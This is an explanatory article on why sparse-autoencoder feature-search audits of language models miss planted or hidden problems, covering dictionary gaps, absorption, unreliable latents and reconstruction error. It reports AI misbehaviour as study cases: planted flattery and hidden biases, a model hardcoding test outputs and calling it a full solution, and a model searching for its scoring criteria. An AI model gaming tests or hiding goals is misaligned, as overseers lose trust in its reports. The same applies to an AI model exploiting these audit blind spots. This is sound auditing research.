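# False negatives in automated AI safety audits that search a fixed list of features

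## How a feature-search audit works and where it can miss

A feature-search audit checks a language model's safety by examining its internal activity as well as its answers. Software translates this activity into a fixed list of labelled features, such as "strategic manipulation" or "security bypass", and an auditor searches the list for signs of deception, hidden goals or other problems. The auditor can be a person or an auditing agent, which is a second language model that uses tools to investigate the first autonomously.

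Some developers run such searches before they release a model. Anthropic tried the technique, among others, in its February 2026 assessment of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and in April it reported a larger search on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes an agent that reads free-text explanations of internal activity, without a fixed list of labels.

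A clean audit reports no sign of the problem it looked for. It is a false negative if the model has the problem anyway. Among models that have the problem, the detection rate is the share that an audit flags, and the miss rate is the remaining share. Researchers can't compute these rates on ordinary models because they don't know which problems those models have. They therefore train a problem into a model on purpose, which is called a planted behaviour, and count how often the audit finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) lists the question "Did our audit catch everything?" as one of two major challenges for alignment audits, along with the human research time they take.

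The way the feature list is made can cause a false negative on its own, even if the model does not try to evade the audit.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the token's activation at that layer. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. The open model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things.

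A feature is a property that the model itself represents, for example that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Most work on the subject assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation x is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here v₁ is the direction of feature 1, and a₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The sum is sparse, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token, because most features have nothing to do with that token.

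A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this superposition and demonstrated it in small artificial networks, where the directions settled into shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The paper called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

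*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case of superposition, in which a single number stores two on-off features. Feature A adds 1 to the number and feature B subtracts 1, so a positive value means A, a negative value means B, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero and a reader concludes that both are absent. If each feature is on for 1% of tokens, independently of the other, this happens on one token in 10,000, so rare features can share a number with few errors.

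How much of a feature can be recovered depends on the kind of readout. The rule just described treats positive and negative values differently, which a linear readout cannot do because it can only multiply and add. In this example, a linear readout leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations with labelled examples of one concept. If a probe is linear, a poor score does not establish that the feature is absent.

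Some combinations of features produce activations that no readout can decode. Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on alone, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers it exactly. If all three are on with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when no feature is on. Large activation spaces have much more room than a plane. With 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the classical lower bound on the largest overlap between any two is only about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

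### Sparse autoencoders and the feature vocabulary

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so auditors must estimate one. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries in a large learned list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the SAE's two halves as follows, apart from differences in notation:

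Encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix E, adds a list of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The output z has one number for each entry in the learned list. Each entry is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its number in z is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, which is a column of the matrix D, then adds the results and the constants c to get the rebuilt activation x̂. The columns of D together form the dictionary.

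Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many tokens:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all the numbers in z, so it grows as more latents fire or fire more strongly. The constant λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A high λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy of the activation. Some newer designs drop the ‖z‖₁ term and keep only a set number of the largest values in z.

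For Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents, 32 for each dimension of the model's activations, on 500 million tokens of web text. They aimed for between 80 and 320 active latents per token. The list of latents is fixed once training ends. The training loss rewards reconstructing those activations accurately from few latents. Researchers hope that these latents will turn out to be the model's own features, but the loss doesn't measure whether they are, or take meaning or safety into account.

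The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The standard measure of its size is explained variance:

Explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

In this formula, x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means a copy no better than always guessing the average. One minus the explained variance is the fraction of variance unexplained. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on real language models, fully trained SAEs explained about 85% of the variance. Lower values are also common. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained shared dictionaries on four language models at a time and left between 31% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model.

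Explained variance is an average over everything in the activations, so it is a weak guide to any one feature. An SAE can miss a feature that is rare, or that changes the activations only slightly, with almost no effect on its score. In a synthetic test with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

A latent begins as an unnamed direction, and a language model usually writes its label. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model receives ten documents in which the latent fired, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten in which it did not, then infers a short description of what activates the latent. The label is therefore based on twenty documents but is used to describe the latent's behaviour on all text. Wu and Che treat such automatic labels as hypotheses and test them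 with new examples, altered prompts and interventions on the model.

The dictionary together with its labels is the feature vocabulary, and it contains everything that a feature-search audit is able to report.

### The audit, step by step

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They gave an auditing agent various tools to find these behaviours. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool is a convenient example because they published each of its settings.

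The auditor first chooses prompts, here 50 generic questions for investigating a model. The target model processes them, and the tool records its activations at layer 50. The tool then breaks these activations into latents using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Goodfire trained for the original Llama model and published with labels. For each token, the tool keeps the 50 latents that fire most strongly.

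That still leaves far too much to read, so a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filters the list in two passes. It first discards latents whose labels describe grammar or other low-level properties. It then scores whether the remaining labels at each token share a theme and drops every token that scores below 0.4, on the assumption that unrelated labels are probably noise.

The auditing agent, also Claude Haiku 4.5, reads what is left, looks for a pattern in the labels, forms a hypothesis and tests it by questioning the target. For one target with a planted scepticism toward AI regulation, the SAE tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and a separate language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.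 A developer auditing a new model can't check guesses this way, because there is no known behaviour to compare them with.

An audit can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and searching for transcripts where it appears. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, using an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its researchers started with a list of concepts including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and unsafe behaviour. An automated pipeline found latents for these concepts by comparing matched pairs of texts with and without them. The researchers then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a chosen latent fired strongly enough to fall in the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed the harmless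 ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying clusters. In one transcript found this way, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score.

In the same system card, Anthropic also draws a conclusion from inactive latents. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to read certain database records that contained the answer. It wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the query, which suggested to Anthropic that the breach was an accident. Latents for cheating and for holding privileged information fired as soon as the answer appeared. This gives the inference some support, because it shows that the dictionary contained relevant, working latents. The inference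 still assumes that one of them would have fired if the model had made the query too broad on purpose.

### Five conditions for a detection

For an audit of this kind to detect a problem, five things must all go right.

1. The computation runs on the audit's prompts. One planted behaviour in AuditBench, Contextual Optimism, consists of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaving normally with everyone else. If no prompt presents the user as an Anthropic researcher, the model has no occasion to show the bias, and its activations may contain nothing to find. None of the tools that read or alter the model's internals helped the agent here. What did help was a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic.

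2. The dictionary has a latent for the computation. The SAE in AuditBench belongs to the original Llama model, so its training came to an end without any example of the planted behaviours. If planting a behaviour gives the model a new feature, the audit can see that feature only as far as older latents happen to respond to it. Each dictionary also covers a single layer, and a property that the model represents only at other layers is outside it.

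3. The latent fires. A latent can exist and still stay at zero on many of the tokens where it ought to respond. Its sensitivity is how often it fires when the concept in its label is present. It must also fire strongly enough to pass the audit's cut-off. A latent that ranks 51st on a token does not reach the agent in AuditBench, and one in the 98th percentile would not have flagged a transcript of Claude Mythos Preview.

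4. The label makes the latent findable. Suppose that a latent fires whenever a model misleads a customer, but that most of its strongest examples happen to be polite business letters. A labelling model might then call it "formal correspondence". An auditor who searches for "deception" will not find it, and an automatic filter may throw it out as a matter of style. In this case the relevant signal is present in the data from the audit, under a name that gives no reason to look at it.

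5. The auditor draws the right conclusion. Another AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely reproduces the expected test results, and then presents this as a full solution. The SAE tool surfaced a latent with the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which bears directly on the behaviour. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating itself.

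An audit with five fairly reliable stages is much less reliable than any one of them. In a hypothetical example, an auditor examines 100 models that all have the same kind of problem, and 80% of the models that reach each stage continue to the next.

| Condition | Share that meets it, given all the earlier ones (invented) | Models left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The computation runs on the prompts | 80% | 80 |
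| The dictionary has a latent for it | 80% | 64 |
| The latent fires | 80% | 51 |
| The label makes it findable | 80% | 41 |
| The auditor draws the right conclusion | 80% | 33 |

The detection rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. About two of every three audits find no problem even though every model has one.

The multiplication is valid only because each percentage is conditional on the earlier ones. Written out, with the vertical bar meaning "given that this and everything before it holds":

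P(detection) = P(runs) × P(has a latent | runs) × P(fires | has a latent) × P(findable | fires) × P(right conclusion | findable)

The rate for each condition has to be measured among cases that meet the earlier conditions, because the overall average may be different. For instance, common topics probably tend to have both a latent and a clear label, so the share of good labels among latents that exist and fire may well differ from the share across the whole dictionary. Similarly, to estimate the last term, the auditor's success rate, researchers would have to count only the cases in which the auditor had access to a findable label for the problem.

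Extra effort also affects the five conditions differently. Using more varied prompts makes the harmful computation more likely to run at some point, while adding auditing agents raises the chance that one of them reads the evidence correctly. In 2025, Anthropic tested auditing agents on a model with a planted hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These agents could also chat with the model and search its training data, so the gain can't be attributed to feature search alone.

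Neither kind of effort changes the feature vocabulary. If a latent is missing from the dictionary, no agent using that dictionary can find it, and a misleading label misleads them all in much the same way. Extra prompts help somewhat with an unreliable latent by giving it more chances to fire, but they don't help with the kinds of text on which it never fires.

With the invented figures, each run has a 33% chance of detecting the problem. If a developer ran the audit ten times on the same model, with new prompts and a new agent each time, and the runs were independent, at least one would detect the problem about 98% of the time. But the runs share one dictionary and one set of labels. If the dictionary, firing and label conditions are settled once for each model, all three hold for only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the models, or 51%. Ten runs would bring the detection rate almost to 51%, and further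 runs could not raise it above that.

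## Features the dictionary never learned or only partly tracks

An SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, so a rare feature has little effect on it. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature that is on for a fraction p of tokens, always with strength a. If the feature's direction doesn't overlap with any other, its absence adds a² to the squared error on each of those tokens, and p × a² to the average. At strength 1, a feature on one token in 100 adds 0.01, and a feature on one token in a million adds 0.000001. With a limited number of latents, training reaches a lower loss by using them for common features. A rare feature can still get a latent if it is very strong, because the strength is squared.

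Rare features also take longer to learn. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) showed that the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Suppose the second most common feature is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on down to the 16,384th. Plain gradient descent then takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. Many SAEs are trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the updates and, under simplifying assumptions, lowers the minimum ratio to 128. A training run can therefore end with the common features well learned and the rare ones barely learned.

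### A test with 3,200 known features

Researchers can count the features a dictionary missed only in artificial data, where they know every feature. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect dictionary with one latent per feature was possible.

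The four types limit the number of active latents in different ways. TopK keeps the 20 largest values for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so a single activation can have more or fewer than 20. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own.

In the first setting, every feature was on in 0.625% of the samples. A feature counted as learned if some latent's direction had a similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK learned only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also learned almost none, while TopK learned 99.9% of them. Rarity can't be the cause of these failures, because all the features were equally common. The three unsuccessful types had learned other directions that reconstruct the data fairly well, explaining about 67%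 of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for such alternatives.

The second setting imitated the long tail of frequencies in real models, with features that fired on anywhere from one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9% of the features in this setting. TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The rarest half of the features produced less than 1% of all firings, so an SAE could omit all 1,600 of them with almost no effect on its score.

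### Is random data a fair model of a language model?

The experiment is probably too hard in one respect, because its features overlap more than those in a real model would. It uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and a rough calculation gives each feature an overlap of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. The corresponding average is 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, would need about a billion features to reach even 0.15.

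The synthetic task is too easy in other respects. Its features fire independently of each other, whereas real concepts occur together and form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" and "dog" do. The dictionary also has the right number of latents, which nobody knows for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

SynthSAEBench includes correlated features, feature hierarchies and unequal feature frequencies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of only 4,096 latents on it, because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than the model has features. At least three quarters of the features therefore had no latent of their own. They scored each latent by its F1 for the feature it matched best, which falls when the latent fires wrongly or fails to fire when it should. The best SAE type, Matryoshka, reached about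 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout could recover the information.

The F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, so features without a latent don't lower it as they do the 7–9% recovery rate. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, the average similarity between true features and learned directions was only 0.31 to 0.50 for three of them, depending on the SAE type and the number of active latents. Explained variance was between 77% and 89%. TopK again did best, with similarities of 0.64 and 0.83.

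The two groups disagree about which design is best. Matryoshka had the lowest similarity in Korznikov and colleagues' runs but the highest in those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK. TopK's lead also disappeared on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues consider it an artefact of the simplified data. Recovery rates evidently depend on the data and the training settings, so 7–9% is not a reliable estimate of the share of a model's features that a real dictionary contains. In both tests, however, an SAE could explain most of the variance while lacking most of the features.

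Neither test provides much evidence about extremely rare features in real models. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is active on about one token in 2,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include in the benchmark.

### Partly random dictionaries with good scores

Since nobody can count the recovered features in a real model, researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well these scores separate a trained dictionary from one that is partly random. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three kinds of restricted SAE. In the first, the latents' directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed,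 so training could change only each latent's threshold and its direction in the decoder.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
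|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary that stayed near its random start also had labels nearly as good as the trained one's. A language model that read only a latent's label could predict with 88% accuracy which texts would activate the latent, compared with 90% for the fully trained dictionary. Yet Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent in the near-random dictionary could move close enough to match a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction.

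Training does improve a dictionary. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But a dictionary that almost certainly lacks the model's own features can score nearly as well, so clear labels and good benchmark scores don't prove that a developer's dictionary contains them.

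*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* proves that an SAE can recover a feature's direction without recovering when the feature fires, and vice versa. An auditor mostly needs to know when the feature fires, so a latent with the wrong direction can still be useful if it fires at the right times.

### Latents that cover only part of a concept

One well-known reason a latent misses part of its concept is absorption, in which a general latent stays at zero wherever a more specific latent fires.

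The sparsity term in the loss produces absorption even in a simple case. Let g be a model's direction for lying, and let s be a direction the model adds when the lie is about test results, where g and s are orthogonal unit vectors. An ordinary lie has the activation g, and a lie about test results has the activation g + s. A faithful dictionary has one latent with direction g and another with direction s. An absorbing dictionary keeps g for the first latent but gives the second the direction (g + s)/√2, which includes lying.

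| Activation | Faithful: latents 1 and 2 | Sum | Absorbing: latents 1 and 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (ordinary lie) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| g + s (lie about test results) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower loss because the sparsity term penalizes the sum of the latents' values. To compute the first latent, its encoder only has to subtract s from g, which gives 1 for an ordinary lie and 0 for a lie about test results. Training SAEs with a limit on the number of active latents similarly favors absorption, because a lie about test results then activates one latent instead of two.

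An auditor who searches this dictionary for "lying" finds the first latent and confirms that it fires on ordinary lies, but it doesn't fire when the model lies about test results. The second latent fires on those lies, but the search finds it only if its label mentions lying.

More data or a better optimiser wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* finds that the sparse reconstruction objective can itself cause absorption, as well as merging, where one latent represents several features. Changing the objective may help, and *C²R* (2026) adds a training term intended to reduce absorption. In a check of 26 features for the letters of the alphabet, rare letters such as Q, J and X were absorbed no more than common ones. Rarity makes a feature more likely to be omitted from the dictionary, but it may not make absorption worse.

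The encoder's simplicity causes further errors. In most SAEs, each latent depends on a single weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if feature directions overlap, such a sum generally can't give the exact probability that a feature is on. They use the example of wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Seeing a wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, by an amount that depends on how wet the grass is. A single weighted sum can't fully represent that dependence.

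### How often latents fail to fire

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents fire. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, asked a language model to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those activated it. They used no label, so a wrong label could not distort the result.

Most latents in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B did well. But of 1,347 latents with very accurate labels, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good examples, the researchers showed human judges 62 that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with other texts. The judges rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the latent.

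These figures probably understate the problem for audits. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In dictionaries of a million latents, these two filters removed an average of 79%. The test also checks a latent only on texts like those that already activate it. The absorbing "lying" latent above would pass, because its examples and the new texts would all be ordinary lies.

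An auditor can reduce such misses by choosing an SAE with more active latents per token. Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity in these SAEs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in artificial data. However, these SAEs also produce more false firings, which the auditor has to sort through.

### Dictionaries made for another model or other text

A dictionary is trained on one model's activations on a particular set of text. Developers often fine-tune the model afterwards (train it further on selected examples), and training a new dictionary each time takes a lot of compute. An older dictionary will still work for features that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, but it may barely respond to a new feature. If the new feature were a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 131,072 random latents would have an overlap of only about 0.07, so most of the feature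 would end up in the reconstruction error.

Fine-tuning may also reuse features the model already has, in which case the old dictionary can still be informative. This seems to have happened in AuditBench, where the original Llama model's dictionary had latents for AI regulation that helped expose a planted bias on that subject.

Wu and Che measured a more extreme mismatch, between different families of models. A shared dictionary left 35% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained when Mistral was among the models used to train it, and 59% when Mistral was left out and the researchers fitted only a new decoder. For Qwen the figure rose from 53% to 73%. A fine-tuned model is much closer to its original than Mistral is to Qwen, so the loss should usually be smaller. But even if the average loss is small, the dictionary could still miss the feature an audit is looking for.

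The text used to train an SAE can affect which features it captures, even if the model stays the same. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on chat data captured the features behind a chat model's refusals, but SAEs trained on the kind of text used for a model's initial training did not.

### Attempts to fill the gaps

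Larger dictionaries find more features, but even very large ones have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, while a dictionary of 34 million latents for that model had latents for only about 60% of them. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), many of the extra latents in larger dictionaries are narrower versions of latents that smaller ones already have. This may be one reason why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in dictionaries of a million latents (0.85–0.87) than in those of 65,000 (0.92–0.94).

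Vafaii and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Over this 32-fold increase, the accuracy of single latents at detecting concepts rose by only about 0.6 percentage points for two standard SAE types, and from 77.1% to 78.9% for their own method, BeFOND, which speeds up the learning of rare features and replaces the one-step encoder with repeated estimates. BeFOND was also the best of the methods they tested at detecting the rarest quarter of features in SynthSAEBench, where the dictionary had one latent available per feature. However, BeFOND needs more computation, and the rarest features in that benchmark are still fairly common by the standards of a safety audit.

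Another option is to train the whole dictionary on one subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general-purpose SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance. Some of their latents represented specific ideas such as infectious mononucleosis, while the medically relevant latents in a general dictionary included one for the word "often". A developer could do the same with transcripts of deception or sabotage, but it would first have to collect them, and the dictionary might still lack features for kinds of misconduct missing from the collection.

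Wu and Che instead use a reference set of features from several models. A second, smaller dictionary handles whatever their shared dictionary fails to reconstruct in a new model, so common features don't take up its latents. They planted three hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six test runs, a latent for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary. On Mistral, the best such latent ranked only 12th in an ordinary SAE trained for that model.

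This is a strong result for finding a feature that the reference models lack. But the ranking compared transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't, so the researchers had to know what they were looking for. The method also treats anything that all the reference models share as normal, so a tendency to deceive that they all had would not stand out.

### Is strategic deception likely to be missing?

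In strategic deception, a model deliberately misleads someone to achieve a goal. Ordinary web text contains many lies, for example in novels and court reports, but a model processing that text is only reading about them. A feature specific to the model's own plans to deceive may hardly ever be active there. A feature that is on for one token in ten million would fire about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used to train each SAE, so training would be unlikely to assign it a latent. The missing refusal features support this argument, because chat models also produce refusals but seldom read them.

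Other evidence suggests that dictionaries do learn some of these features. Models may use the same features to deceive as they use to understand deception in stories, and those features are common enough to get latents. The "strategic manipulation" latent that fired when Claude Mythos Preview searched for its scoring criteria fits this explanation. So does a result from Wu and Che, who trained their shared dictionaries only on web text. By comparing refusals with compliant answers, they found latents connected with refusal. Strengthening these latents raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, without causing refusals of harmless requests. The dictionaries had therefore captured at least some information about refusal without any chat data.

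A dictionary probably has some latents for deception, but it seems quite likely to miss some kinds of deception. A developer that has transcripts of a particular kind can test for it by measuring how often the relevant latents fire on them. Without such transcripts, it can't run this test, and the SAE's training text probably had few examples of that kind either.

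## What the reconstruction error contains

Features without a latent end up in the reconstruction error, which a feature-search audit does not examine. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simple formula can predict much of this error, so auditors cannot dismiss it all as random noise.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined published SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations.

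They then looked for a matrix B that turns an activation into a prediction of its own reconstruction error:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000, so B couldn't score well by memorising examples. B explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and the paper's summary figure is about half. The error's length was easier to predict. A linear formula for the squared length usually explained 70% to 95% of its variation, with a summary figure of over 90%.

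Features missing from the dictionary would make part of the error linearly predictable from the activation. If a missing feature has strength a and its direction v is at right angles to everything the dictionary represents, the error contains the feature's whole contribution, av. A linear map can recover av exactly by projecting the activation onto v. The predictable part of the error may therefore consist largely of missing features.

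Another possible explanation is shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, and B might only have been correcting for this. If so, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations, with a similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. Where a small SAE had a large error, a larger one usually did too. An auditor who adds a bigger dictionary of the same kind should therefore expect large errors on many of the same passages.

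### The part that larger dictionaries do not remove

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to SAEs with about 60 active latents per token:

Fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

Here W is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125, so the SAE leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained. With 64 times as many latents (1,048,576), the second term falls to 0.033 and the unexplained share to about 22%, a drop of only nine percentage points. If the trend continued, another 64-fold increase, to 67 million latents, would lower the unexplained share to 19.5%, and no dictionary could get below 18.6%.

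*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) found a floor in GPT-4 as well. As training compute grew, a closely related measure of error approached 0.09 instead of zero. Shi and colleagues describe the cause of such floors as unresolved.

Part of the floor on Gemma is nonlinear error, which Engels and colleagues define as what remains after they add the linear prediction Bx to the SAE's reconstruction. It stayed at about 12.2% of the variance across the dictionary sizes they tested. Only the linearly predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so they infer that it contains the absent features, which larger dictionaries gradually learn. The rest of the predictable part, which they call linear error, would remain at any dictionary size. The fitted values give the following breakdown.

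| Part of the error | Linearly predictable? | Shrinks in larger dictionaries? | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Yes | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Linear error | Yes | No | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | No | No | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total unexplained variance | | | 31.1% | 21.9% |

Engels and colleagues propose that an activation contains a dense part as well as a sparse sum of features. The dense part could be noise, or structure that no short list of directions can express. The SAE also adds its own errors, such as giving a latent the wrong strength. They suspect that linear error comes mostly from the dense part and nonlinear error mostly from the SAE's own errors.

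They tested the method on artificial activations, which they made by adding known amounts of noise to SAE reconstructions. Their estimates of the dense part and of the SAE's mistakes correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method didn't work on artificial activations made from random directions, so it depends on assumptions about how real activations are built. At four other layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error also seemed to shrink somewhat in larger dictionaries.

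If nonlinear error contains few undiscovered features, a new SAE should find less structure in it than in the predictable component. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each component. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable component, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear component may well contain some features too.

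The error is also hard to reduce. A slower, more powerful method of choosing which latents to activate lowered total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model could predict only 6–10% of the total error.

Further training wouldn't necessarily help either. Once training has converged, no small change in a latent's activity can lower the loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this to show that the error can't contain patterns too similar to the concepts the dictionary has learned. But a feature that varies widely while the latents are off can stay in the error permanently, and a stronger sparsity penalty makes it easier for features to stay there. The guarantee about similar patterns also applies only to the kind of text used in training. When SAEs trained on web text processed computer code,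 the error contained structure that would have been useful for them to capture.

### What the model loses without the error

Researchers test whether the model uses the information in the error by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and letting the model continue from there. Its next-token predictions get worse, measured as an increase in cross-entropy loss. Engels and colleagues then added back either the linearly predictable error or the nonlinear error. Each reversed part of the increase, roughly in proportion to its size, though the predictable part may have had a slightly larger effect. So even if the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes, an auditor who reads only the reconstruction sees something different from what the model uses.

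According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length, which suggested that the errors are unusually damaging. Later studies found no such excess when they compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. SAE errors thus seem to affect the model about as much as an ordinary change of content would.

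These are averages over ordinary text, so they reveal little about computations that matter only on rare tokens.

### Why a small error can matter

Explained variance measures the size of the error, while the error's effect depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose that a later layer computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, w · x, and that the model gives a false answer if the result is above zero. If x̂ replaces x, the result changes by

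w · (x − x̂)

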